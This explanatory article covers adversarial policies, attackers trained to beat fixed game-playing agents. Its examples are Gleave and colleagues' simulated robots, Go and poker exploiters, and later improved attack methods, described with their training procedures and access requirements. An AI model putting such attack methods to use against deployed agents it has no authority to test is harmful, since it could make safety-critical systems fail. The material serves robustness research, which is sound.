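# Adversarial policies: how trained attackers beat stronger game-playing agents, and what this implies for combat AI

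## Self-play and the belief that it produces robust agents

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat one particular game-playing agent. It wins by bringing that agent into situations the agent handles badly, and may otherwise play poorly enough to lose to a human amateur. The idea goes back to *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), in which an opponent that falls over beats simulated robots. In 2022 a trained attacker beat KataGo, a Go program well above the level of any human professional. In both cases the beaten agent, or victim, had learned by self-play, which means training in games against copies of itself. Researchers had reasons to expect that such training would leave little for an opponent to exploit. Those reasons matter outside board games too, because developers of agents for air combat and cyber defence also rely on reinforcement learning.

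### Policies, self-play and tree search

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Here the rule is usually a neural network that takes the observation as numbers (a board position, say, or the joint angles of a robot) and outputs a probability for each possible action. Reinforcement learning trains the network by trial and error. The agent acts and collects a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In a game, the reward can be just +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

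Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. An agent learning such a game needs good opponents, which are hard to supply. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that an agent soon learns nothing from a much weaker opponent, because it wins every game whatever it does and the training signal fades to zero. Self-play avoids this problem by having the agent play current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is.

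DeepMind's AlphaZero is the standard example, and KataGo follows its design closely. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, one network takes in a board position and produces two outputs: a probability for each legal move, and a single number that estimates how the game will end. The program then runs a tree search. It grows a tree of possible continuations, adding about one position per pass, and each pass starts at the current position and walks down the tree, picking at every step the move with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives the score of a move *c* as

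$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(c)}$$

where *V(c)* is the average estimate over the positions already examined below that move, *P(c)* is the network's probability for it, *N(c)* counts the passes that have gone through it, and *N* counts the passes through all the moves available at that point. Suppose *N* is 100. A favourite with an estimate of 0.50, a probability of 0.6 and 80 passes scores about 0.58. A neglected rival with an estimate of 0.40, a probability of 0.2 and 9 passes scores 0.62, so the next pass goes to the rival, although it looks worse so far. When the passes run out, the program plays the most-visited move or draws one in proportion to the counts.

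A program's number of visits is the number of positions it examines in this way before each move, and more visits mean stronger play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the strongest KataGo network of 2022 plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search, and that it is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits.

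Search corrects many of the network's errors, but the network supplies both quantities that guide the search. By Wu's formula, if the network gives an untried move a probability of one in ten thousand, the move gets a bonus of only 0.11 after a million passes. During training, KataGo mixes random noise into the move probabilities at the root of the tree so that the search tries some moves it would otherwise ignore. Wu found that this was sometimes not enough, because a good move might get a poor first estimate and the search would then drop it. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of passes through every root move that the search has tried.

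In self-play training, the program plays both sides of a game, using search to choose its moves. The algorithm then adjusts the network to predict the search's move choices and the final result. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from. AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules, and did not lose a game in a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a champion chess program. KataGo's first main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced about 4.2 million games. The only test for each new KataGo network was a match against the current one, which it replaced if it won at least 100 of 200 games.

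### Best response and exploitability

Match results show how an agent does against the opponents it happens to meet. To ask how it would do against the worst possible opponent, game theorists hold its policy fixed and look for the policy that scores highest against it, which they call the best response. Exploitability is the amount by which that best response beats what perfect play would give:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v^*$$

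Here *u(π′, π)* is the average payoff to an opponent *π′* playing against *π*, and *v\** is the value of the game, the payoff to the opponent's side if both sides played perfectly.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The value of the game is zero. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, for an average of 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 points per game. Always playing rock breaks even and always playing scissors loses 0.10, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.10. Only a player who mixes the three equally has an exploitability of zero. An opponent who picks each move with equal probability breaks even on average against the first player, so average results against such opponents would not reveal the flaw.

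In a large game, nobody can calculate exactly how exploitable an agent is. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes the calculation as barely feasible for one form of two-player poker with about 10^14 decision points; Go has roughly 10^170. Researchers can instead train an opponent and measure how much it wins, which gives a lower bound on the true figure. The paper also notes that exploitability is a blunt measure. A strong chess agent that loses to one particularly clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as an agent that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. The paper suggests also considering how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance how much training it takes. This is more informative for comparing real systems.

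### Why self-play looked safe

The informal argument for self-play is that if an agent has a weakness, its opponent, a copy of itself, gains by exploiting it. Training makes the copy do so more often, and the agent then benefits from learning a defence. Wang and colleagues concede that self-play will tend to have already found the easy exploits, and that the agent will tend to have learned to defend against them.

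The hope also had mathematical support. In fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, each player repeatedly plays a best response to the average of the other's past play. In two-player zero-sum games, these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still reports that self-play provably converges to such an equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, where both players see everything. Go and chess are games of this kind, and by 2018 programs trained through self-play were also beating the strongest opponents.

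The proofs, though, concern idealised versions of self-play. Brown's players compute exact best responses. A real training run updates a network of limited size in small steps, and the network learns only from positions reached in its own games. KataGo trained on a few million games, and there are far too many possible games for any computer to play them all. The network has to extrapolate when it evaluates positions that two sensible copies of the same program never reach.

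Balduzzi and colleagues had already identified a second weakness of the argument. They wrote out self-play as an algorithm in which each new agent improves against the one before, and pointed out that it assumes an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in transitive games, where players can be ranked so that the higher-ranked beat the lower. It fails in non-transitive games, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. If naive self-play starts from the player above who favors rock, the best response is to play paper every time. The best response to that is scissors every time, then rock, then paper again. Each agent clearly beats the previous one, but the cycle never ends. Self-play has also made the agent more exploitable, since a player who always chooses paper has an exploitability of 1, ten times that of the starting player.

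Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any game of this symmetric, zero-sum type splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. How robust self-play makes an agent depends on the size of the cyclic part. There was reason to think this part was small in Go, because they associated cycles mostly with games that have simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as poker and StarCraft, and Go has neither.

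Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, later turned this intuition into a hypothesis. They pictured a game's strategies as a spinning top, with skill as the height and the amount of cycling as the width. At middling skill, many styles beat one another in circles. Towards the top, these cycles shrink and skill decides the outcome. The paper proves that Go contains cycles of at least 2^1000 strategies, but the strategies in the proof are artificial and not strong. They use their early moves to signal which strategy they are, then win or lose by prearrangement. For evidence, the researchers sampled about a thousand agents per game in a range of games and found the predicted shape in all those that people play for enjoyment. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 game records of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

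If the hypothesis is right, cycles should hardly trouble a program as strong as KataGo, but the evidence supports that conclusion less well than it seems to. The Go in the experiment was played on a 3×3 board, and the sampled agents were mostly search programs of varying depth, along with some that tried to lose. None had trained to beat a particular opponent. Such a sample can show that cycles are rare among the strong players one would ordinarily meet, but it provides almost no evidence about whether someone who looks for a cycle can find one. The theorem behind the method is also weaker than the picture suggests. It guarantees that a group of stronger strategies, played as a mixture, does at least as well as a weaker group, but a single strong agent may still lose to a single weak one.

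Czarnecki and colleagues say that human players had found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program for the computer game Dota 2, and that cycles may cause more problems for learning algorithms than for people. *JiangJun* also reports a cycle among successive versions of an AlphaZero-style xiangqi program.

### Attacks before 2019

Researchers did attack learned policies in these years, but mostly by another route. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained agents on four Atari games with three different algorithms and then altered the images that reached the network. Their method, borrowed from work on image classifiers, computes for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would do more to push the network away from the action it currently prefers, and then moves every pixel by a tiny amount ε in that direction:

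$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

where *x* is the image, *θ* stands for the network's weights, and *J* grows as the network's output moves away from its preferred action *y*. With ε at 0.001, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the agent's score fell in many cases by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image has brightness steps of about 0.004, so the altered picture, saved in that format, is the same picture. Another variant changed a few pixels by a lot, and in Pong the best such change was to paint in a fake ball below the real one. All the agents were vulnerable, those trained with the DQN algorithm more than the others.

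These attacks require extensive access to the victim. The attacker needs the victim's weights to compute the perturbations, although Huang and colleagues showed that perturbations computed on a separately trained agent for the same game still did damage, only less. Most importantly, the attacker must be able to write to the victim's input, and Gleave and colleagues explain why an opponent usually cannot. A pedestrian or another driver can change what a self-driving car's camera records by moving around, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can send orders to an exchange, where a rival's program will read them, but cannot rewrite a third party's orders. Huang and colleagues did imagine a physical version of the attack, in which paint on a road confuses a lane-following car. Go does not allow even that, because a player can only place a stone or pass.

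In the summer of 2017, a human player exposed a weakness in a self-play agent using only legal moves. OpenAI had built a bot for the one-on-one form of Dota 2, in which each player steers a hero and tries to kill the other or destroy a defensive tower. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the bot learned from scratch by self-play, used no tree search, and beat the top professionals who faced it that week, including the former world champion Dendi. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days later, adds that a professional called Pajkatt had won a game against the bot earlier in the week. He bought a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early, then baited the bot into a fight and used the wand to heal himself. The bot was generally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent with an early wand.

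OpenAI then set the bot up at an event where players took it on in more than 1,000 games and tried to beat it any way they could. Three kinds of tactic worked. Some players lured dozens of the computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, into chasing them around the map until the bot's tower fell. Others bought two cheap items that made them faster than the bot at the start and used the speed to get an early kill. A third group landed several hard-to-aim spells in the opening moments, which takes ordinary skill and is little evidence of blind spots. The creep tactic is the interesting one because it hardly involves fighting the bot. OpenAI did not report how many games people won, so the failure rate is unknown. Dota also hides information from the players, and theory already allowed for cycles in games of that sort. OpenAI explained that situations very different from those in training could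 still confuse the bot. It expected to fix the weaknesses in one-on-one play much as it had fixed the one Pajkatt exploited, when it added his purchase to the items available in training. For the full five-against-five game, it wrote, it would need a system that copes with situations it has never seen.

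## 2019: simulated robots beaten by an opponent that falls over

The people who beat OpenAI's Dota bot searched for its weaknesses by hand. In 2019 Gleave and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used a learning algorithm to do the searching. They took simulated robots that OpenAI had trained by self-play in contests such as a penalty shootout, stopped them from learning any further, and trained a new opponent against each one. The new opponent could not directly alter the robot's software or inputs and could only move its own body. In two of the four games, it learned to win while lying on the ground.

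### How a fixed victim turns two players into one

Game theorists call this kind of contest a Markov game. At each time step, the game has a state *s*, here the positions and velocities of both bodies and of the ball if there is one. Each player picks an action, here a set of forces for its joints. A transition function *T* then determines the next state, and a reward function *R* determines each player's reward. Learning is hard when both players learn at once, because the best action depends on what the opponent does, and the opponent's behavior keeps changing.

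Gleave and colleagues removed this difficulty by holding the victim's policy fixed. The victim then responds to a given situation with the same probabilities for as long as the attack lasts, so the attacker can treat its responses as part of the game's physics. With *α* for the adversary and *ν* for the victim, the new transition and reward functions are

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

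The last expression means that the victim's action comes from its fixed policy *π_ν*. When a goalkeeper swings a leg, for example, the kicker's policy answers with some step or kick, and the simulator works out where both bodies end up. The goalkeeper's learning algorithm receives only the result, as it would if the goalkeeper were alone with an odd piece of machinery. What remains is a one-player problem, which is to find the policy that collects the largest total reward:

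$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

Here *r₀* is the adversary's reward at the first time step, *r₁* its reward at the second, and so on, and the factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less. Gleave and colleagues set *γ* to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. A perfect solution would be the best response to the victim, so the win rate reached in training is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

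An attacker who knows the game's physics still does not know *T_α*, because it depends on the victim's unknown policy. The attacker therefore has to learn by trial and error. This requires only black-box access, meaning the attacker can run the victim and watch what it does but cannot see its weights or internal activations. Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an independent attempt to repeat the experiments, implements the reduction in a few lines of code. The code accepts the attacker's action, gets the victim's action from its policy, passes both to the simulator and returns the attacker's observation and reward. Any standard algorithm for one-player problems can then train the attacker.

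The victims were frozen, so they could not adapt to the attacker. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Gleave said that if someone could wipe his memory after every game of chess and keep playing him, they would probably find a move that reliably made him do something stupid. The result is still relevant in practice because people usually deploy trained networks with fixed weights. Gleave and colleagues expect this most of all in safety-critical systems, where testing every update in the real world is expensive. An equilibrium strategy would not be exploitable even when frozen, so a successful attack shows that self-play had not reached one.

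### The victims and their games

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained the victims for their 2017 paper, *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, to show that competition in a simple world can produce complicated physical skills. The robots learned to run, block, tackle and kick in a physics simulator. Each robot is either a humanoid with 17 powered joints or a four-legged "ant" with 8. It receives numbers that describe its own joints, the forces on its body, and the position of its opponent's joints, with no camera input.

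Gleave and colleagues attacked eleven of these policies in four games. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout, which the goalkeeper wins if the ball stays out and the goalkeeper stays in its area. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids compete in a round arena, and a player wins by staying upright after the other falls. Sumo Ants is the same game with ant-shaped bodies.

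The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Training each agent against only the latest version of its opponent can lead to cycles, and when Bansal and colleagues tried it, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. They then trained each agent against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent, which made training more stable and the policies more robust. Gleave told Filan that his group used these published policies instead of training its own so that nobody could blame the results on poorly trained victims.

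The victims and the adversary were trained with different scoring, which matters for judging the results. Bansal and colleagues gave a successful blocker 1,000 points if it was still standing at the end and none if it had fallen. They also gave a successful goalkeeper 500 extra points for touching the ball and another 500 for staying on its feet, because these bonuses made the defending look more realistic. Gleave and colleagues rewarded their adversary only for winning, so the victims faced an opponent that, unlike those they had practised against, got no reward for staying upright. In sumo, Gleave and colleagues also changed the rule for a player that fell before anyone touched it. Bansal and colleagues had called this a tie, but the new rule counted it as a loss, so an adversary could win without making contact.

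### Training the adversary

The attack used Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, the same standard algorithm that had trained the victims. PPO lets the current policy play for a while, estimates for each action how much better or worse things went than expected, and adjusts the network to maximize

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(l \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(l, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}\right)\right]$$

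Here *Â* is that estimate, and *l* is the probability of the action under the adjusted policy divided by its probability under the old one. When an action turns out well, *Â* is positive, and making the action more likely raises *L*. With *ε* at 0.2, *L* stops rising once the action is 1.2 times as likely as before. The policy therefore changes in small steps, and a lucky episode cannot change it much.

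Each adversary started from random weights and trained for 20 million time steps, which is 2.9% of the shortest victim training run and 1.5% of the longest. In the published setup, the algorithm updated the network after every 16,384 steps, or about 1,200 times. Training one adversary took around 8 hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

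Gleave told Filan that he had not expected this to work, because he saw no way for a beginner to learn from such rare feedback against an opponent that was already very good. He said his co-author Michael Dennis was stubborn enough to keep trying. Gleave's doubt was reasonable, since a blocker that moves at random in You Shall Not Pass wins less than 1% of the time, which left the algorithm with almost no wins to learn from at first.

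For each victim, Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries from different random starting points and reported the best one's results over 1,000 episodes. They tuned the training settings on only two games, Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans. The clearest result came in You Shall Not Pass, which they had not used for tuning.

### What happened in the four games

The adversary in You Shall Not Pass drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up. The runner falls over without the two touching. The adversary won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for the normal blocker that had trained alongside the runner.

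In Kick and Defend the adversary also stays on the ground and makes no attempt to block the ball. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* describes one penalty in which the striker does a sideways dance, stamps its feet, waves one arm and falls over. The improvement over normal play was smaller here because normal goalkeepers already did well. In the example in Gleave and colleagues' slides, the adversary wins 93% of shootouts and a normal goalkeeper wins 80%.

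The adversary cannot win Sumo Humans by falling over, because a player that falls first loses. Instead, it learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring. The first victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% of episodes against the second victim, compared with 71% for a normal opponent, and only 45% against the third, also less than a normal opponent. So it clearly did better than a normal opponent only against the first victim. Still, it is odd that an agent that kneels and barely fights does about as well as a trained wrestler. In Sumo Ants, the adversary did poorly against every victim.

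Safe RL Team found much the same pattern in its own training runs. Its adversary won 71% of episodes in You Shall Not Pass and up to 81% in Kick and Defend, where the kicker appeared not to attempt a kick before time ran out. The second of the three kickers, however, scored about 33% of the time against both its adversary and a normal goalkeeper. The adversaries in Sumo Humans won 70%, 12% and 36% of episodes, and the attack failed against the ant robots. The main result was therefore replicated independently, though with a smaller margin, and the size of the effect depended heavily on the victim.

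In both games with unequal roles, the adversary played the role that wins by default. A goalkeeper wins if the kicker never kicks, so it only has to make the kicker malfunction. An adversarial kicker would have to confuse the goalkeeper and then get up and score. Gleave told Filan that the group tried both roles early on, then concentrated on the goalkeeper because it worked better. He suspected that an adversarial kicker exists but is much harder to find with this kind of training, since current methods are bad at learning to do one thing and then another. The experiments show that an opponent can make a self-play agent defeat itself, but they provide much less evidence about contests where the attacker must also do something difficult.

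### Blinding the victim

To test whether the adversary won by getting in the runner's way, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing the numbers for its opponent's position with fixed values typical of the start of an episode. They left the runner's network unchanged. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of episodes, compared with 14% when it could observe the adversary's position. Since the adversary and the runner's network were the same in both cases, the runner must have been losing because of what it observed.

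The normal blocker won 78% of episodes against the blinded runner but only 47% against the sighted one, so which runner is better depends on the blocker. Self-play has trouble with this kind of non-transitivity, which these games hardly seemed to have. Professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs, and Gleave told Filan that before the project he would have guessed that a penalty shootout was mostly transitive.

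Gleave and colleagues also point out a trade-off: seeing the opponent improves the runner's play in ordinary games, but it also lets the adversary make the runner fall. Extra information never makes an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average, because the reasoner can ignore it, but a trained network has no such guarantee.

The blinding result is less certain outside You Shall Not Pass. Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in the other games. Safe RL Team got the same 99% in You Shall Not Pass, but in Kick and Defend its blinding never helped a kicker against the adversary trained on that kicker, and it generally ruined the kickers' play against normal goalkeepers too. The team attributes this to how some of the games give the robot its opponent's position relative to itself. If those numbers stay fixed, the imaginary opponent follows the robot around. Safe RL Team believes the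 original experiment updated the numbers as the robot moved, which kept the imaginary opponent in one place, and objects that this is implausible without access to the game's internals. The objection is fair against blinding as a practical defence but weaker against blinding as a test of cause, because an experimenter can use whatever access the test needs.

### Unfamiliar situations and chosen ones

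The kickers had trained against upright goalkeepers, not ones writhing on the ground. To test whether any unfamiliar opponent would beat the victims, Gleave and colleagues used two others unlike any the victims had trained against. One took random actions and looks much like the adversary to a human. The other exerted no force and simply collapsed. Both won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and in the sumo games. In Kick and Defend they won between 30% and 50%, presumably in large part because kickers miss on their own, which is still well below the adversary's rate. Gleave also told Filan that OpenAI's team had pushed one of the victims with random forces and that it coped well.

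The victims handled most unfamiliar situations. The runner reaches the line against nearly all the ways an opponent can lie on the ground, and the adversary's training searched for the few that make the runner fall. Someone who had tested the runner on a thousand episodes of random flailing would have seen fewer than ten losses and might have called it robust to strange opponents. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) therefore recommends that developers of safety-critical policies train attackers against those policies before deployment. He notes that people would struggle to find these failures by hand because the adversaries do not look like challenging opponents.

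The adversary's options are still limited. Filan asked how the method differed from older attacks that add noise to a network's input, since these robots receive joint positions as numbers anyway. Gleave answered that limbs cannot pass through each other in the simulator, that joints have limits, and that the adversary must follow the game's rules, for instance by staying inside the goalkeeping area.

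### Why the victims fail

Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim becomes easier to attack as the opponent controls more of what it observes. Research on image classifiers had suggested that they, too, are easier to attack when their inputs have many dimensions. In the sumo game between humanoids, 24 of the numbers each player observes are its opponent's joint positions, compared with 15 in the game between ants. The attack worked far better in the humanoid game.

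This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is weak. Only two body types were available, and they differ in more than the number of joints. An ant has four legs and a low centre of mass, and it stays up even if it applies constant force to its joints, while a humanoid has to keep balancing. Confusing an ant may not be enough to make it fall. Gleave acknowledged the problem to Filan, who suggested having an ant attack a humanoid. OpenAI had not released policies for such a match, and the group had not run it.

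The researchers also recorded the activations (outputs) of the internal layers of a victim's network, 128 numbers at each time step, while it played a normal opponent. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to these records. The model represents the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds and can estimate how probable any new record is. Activations during play against other normal opponents were mostly about as probable as held-out data from the first one. The adversary produced the least probable activations, and they were more widely scattered than those the random opponent produced.

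The analysis shows that the adversary puts the victim's network into an unusual internal state, but it does not explain why the network then fails. The victim's activations were only slightly more probable against the random opponent than against the adversary, yet the random opponent won far less often, and almost never outside Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans, even some normal opponents produced activations as improbable as those produced by the random one. Gleave and colleagues list a monitor that detects unusual activations as future work. Based on these results, it would also raise alarms against opponents that the victim handles easily.

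Gleave offered Filan a guess about the mechanism. In self-play, an agent learns to use any feature that helps against its usual opponent. If the way a goalkeeper faces normally predicts which way it will dive, the kicker would learn to step the other way, and to step further the more the goalkeeper is turned. A goalkeeper that twists its limbs far beyond the normal range would then trigger a step so large that the kicker loses its balance. Gleave did not claim to have tested this, and said that the group did not understand the failures well.

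An experiment Gleave described to Filan gives better evidence of why self-play left the weakness in place. The group began the attack with a normal opponent instead of a random network. It did not improve at all, even though the normal opponent already won many games. The normal opponent had reached a local equilibrium, where no small change to its play won more often against the victim, although a completely different policy would have won far more. Starting from random weights let the attack search elsewhere. The experiment also resolves a doubt about the scoring, because normal opponents could not find the trick even after the bonuses for staying upright were removed.

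The training scheme of Bansal and colleagues helps explain how this could happen. Each victim trained against many old versions of its opponent, but in games with unequal roles these were all versions of a single agent that had learned alongside it. If both sides have the same blind spot, neither gains anything by fixing it. Gleave thought that training against a varied population of agents would explore more widely and probably leave fewer blind spots, although he expected some to remain unless developers used a great deal of computation.

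### The first attempt at a repair

Gleave and colleagues tried to fix the runner's weakness in You Shall Not Pass by giving it another 20 million time steps of training that included the adversary. A runner that practised only against the adversary learned to beat it but forgot how to play a normal blocker. A runner that faced each opponent in half its episodes did better. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the normal blocker's rose from 48% to 57%, so the runner became moderately worse at ordinary play.

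The researchers then repeated the attack against the repaired runner. The table shows how often each blocker won. Its figures for the original runner differ by a point from those above because the paper gives both sets of figures.

| Blocker | Against the original runner | Against the repaired runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 48% | 57% |
| First adversary | 87% | about 10% |
| New adversary, trained on the repaired runner | 76% | 88% |

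The new adversary lies flat on the ground and trips the runner. Gleave considers the repaired runner meaningfully more robust for this reason, and MIT Technology Review took the result as good news, since tripping an opponent is a familiar foul and no longer exploits a glitch. The repair did remove a weakness that an opponent could use without contact. But a new attacker trained by the same method won at least as often as the old one. The runner had learned to defend against one particular attack and, as far as the experiment measured, was as exploitable as before. The experiment covered one victim in one game and one round of repair and renewed attack. Gleave and colleagues proposed repeating the cycle with a growing pool of adversaries, an approach that researchers later tried on KataGo.

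### How good the victims were

According to the authors' slides, all the tests used one family of simulated games and victims trained by self-play. The authors add that the adversary affects the victim's input unusually directly, because moving a joint changes the number that describes it. In most real settings, an attacker's influence would be less direct.

The victims were also far below human level. Gleave told Filan that they were pretty good kickers but were not about to win the World Cup. Wang and colleagues later pointed out that in simulated robotics, an adversary can often win just by causing small changes in the victim's actions. A humanoid must balance constantly, so one misjudged step may make it fall. A Go program chooses among separate moves, so an attacker must get it to play a bad one.

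Gleave said in 2020 that it was an open question whether the attack would work against a system that had beaten top human players. He suspected it would work against a neural network playing alone. He expected a program with tree search to be much harder to beat, because the attacker would have to fool the network even after the program had searched ahead to the consequences of a bad move.

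## Since 2020: better attack methods, less access and more games

In 2020, the same year as Gleave's prediction about tree search, a group at DeepMind published an attack on Go programs that use tree search. The attack needed more access to the victim and far more computing power than the robot attack. Other researchers kept to the simulated robots but changed the adversary's goal. A few studied how little contact with the victim an attacker needs.

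### Searching for the best response

Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against two Go programs built to AlphaZero's design, each of which ran 800 search passes before every move. The attacker has its own network and tree search. At the attacker's turns in the tree, the search picks moves by the usual score. At the victim's turns, it runs the victim's network and picks moves according to the probabilities it returns. The search therefore predicts the replies of one particular victim, including its mistakes, whereas an ordinary search models the opponent as playing about as well as the program itself.

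The method requires gray-box access, meaning the attacker can run the victim's network on any position without seeing its weights. Timbers and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees only the victim's moves could train a copy of the victim and search with that. A poor copy weakens the attack, but whatever the attack wins is still a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

The two victims had learned to evaluate positions differently. One learned to predict the final result of the game, as in the original AlphaZero. The other learned from estimates 25 steps ahead and was clearly the better player, winning about 77% of the games between them. But the attacker won roughly 40% of its games against the stronger program and 20% against the weaker one. A developer who chose between them by a match, as KataGo's developers did with each new network, would have picked the more exploitable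 program.

Neither figure gives a useful lower bound on exploitability, though. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, an attacker that wins 40% of its games averages −0.2 points. If perfect play gives both sides an even chance, a best response averages at least 0. Timbers and colleagues then trained the attacker in stages, first against a victim limited to one search pass per move, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. After this training it won around 90% of games, an average of 0.8 points. Under the same assumption about perfect play, the victim's exploitability is therefore at least 0.8 out of a possible 1. Only the attacker's training had changed, so its earlier failure to win was not evidence that the victims were safe.

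Learned attacks can miss weaknesses in poker too. Timbers and colleagues first checked their method in small games where a computer can calculate the true best response, and it found 95% or more of the available winnings against reasonably good players. Against a reproduction of Slumbot, a strong poker program, it won about 1.26 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). An older method with a hand-written evaluation rule had won 4.02 against the original Slumbot, once its designers limited the attacker to checking and calling in the first two betting rounds. The learned attack therefore probably missed most of what there was to win.

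In the 2020 version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues explain that their Go exploit depends on computer scoring. At the end of a game, human players agree which stones are dead, meaning unable to escape capture, and remove them before counting. Computer scoring leaves dead stones on the board unless the opponent has captured them, so a program can lose a game that human players would agree it had won. The same version describes an attack on chess programs that failed against better-trained ones. Each of the group's training runs used about 128 of Google's specialised processors to generate games, whereas the robot attack had needed only a few ordinary processor cores.

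In 2022 Lan and colleagues attacked Go programs by adding stones to the board, which no real opponent could do. The method resembled the 2017 attacks that altered Atari images. It can show that a program misjudges some positions, but not whether an opponent could bring those positions about in a game.

Researchers now also train exploiters to test finished agents. Ding's 2026 Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning*, reports such tests in FightLadder, a benchmark of two-player fighting video games. Trained exploiters and human players both beat the agents, which were trained with several multi-agent methods. Exploitable agents are less surprising here than in Go, because both fighters move at once and Balduzzi and colleagues had associated cycles with simultaneous moves. The human wins are more informative, because Gleave thought people would struggle to find the robots' failures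 by hand, and in fighting games people evidently can find such failures.

### A different goal for the adversary

In 2021, two related papers gave the adversary a goal besides winning. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Xian Wu and colleagues (not the Wu who wrote KataGo), steered the adversary towards the moves that most change the victim's actions. If a small turn of the goalkeeper's arm greatly changes the kicker's step, for example, the adversary is pushed to move its arm. An adversary trained only on wins gets no such guidance until the kicker falls.

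Wenbo Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-Player Competitive Games*, dropped the assumption that the game is zero-sum. Their adversary maximizes the difference between its own long-run reward and the victim's:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\ \left( V_\alpha - V_\nu \right)$$

where *V_α* is the total reward the adversary can expect and *V_ν* the victim's. In a zero-sum game this changes nothing, because *V_ν* is just −*V_α* and the difference is twice the old goal. It matters once ties are possible. Suppose a win pays 1 while a tie or a loss pays −1. An adversary trained on its own reward has no reason to prefer a tie to a loss. Under the difference, a win counts 2, a tie 0 and a loss −2, so the adversary also learns to stop the victim from winning.

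*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) kept this goal and added a third and a fourth network: an imitator, which learns to act like the victim, and a discriminator, which helps train the imitator. The discriminator takes a situation and an action and estimates the probability *D* that the action came from the real victim. The imitator learns to choose actions that make *D* as high as possible. At every time step, it predicts the victim's next action, and the adversary receives the prediction as an extra input. The attacker still needs only to observe which action the victim takes in each state.

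Early in training, there are few recordings of the victim to learn from. Bui and colleagues therefore also trained an "enhanced" imitator, whose reward at each step is

$$\log D(s, a_\nu) - r_\alpha(s)$$

where *r_α* is the adversary's reward. The imitator now gains by resembling the victim and also by keeping the adversary's reward down, so the adversary practises with forecasts from something like a stronger version of the victim.

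Against the original victims, the adversary with the enhanced imitator won 89% of episodes in Kick and Defend and 72% in Sumo Humans, compared with 80% and 36% for the Guo attack in Bui and colleagues' own runs. The two attacks did equally well in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants, trained adversaries still won 10% of matches or less, while a normal opponent won 39%, but the newer attacks raised the combined share of wins and ties from 56% to about 80%. Bui and colleagues explain that the ant can usually get a draw by jumping to the ground without touching its opponent, so the adversaries learned to settle for draws.

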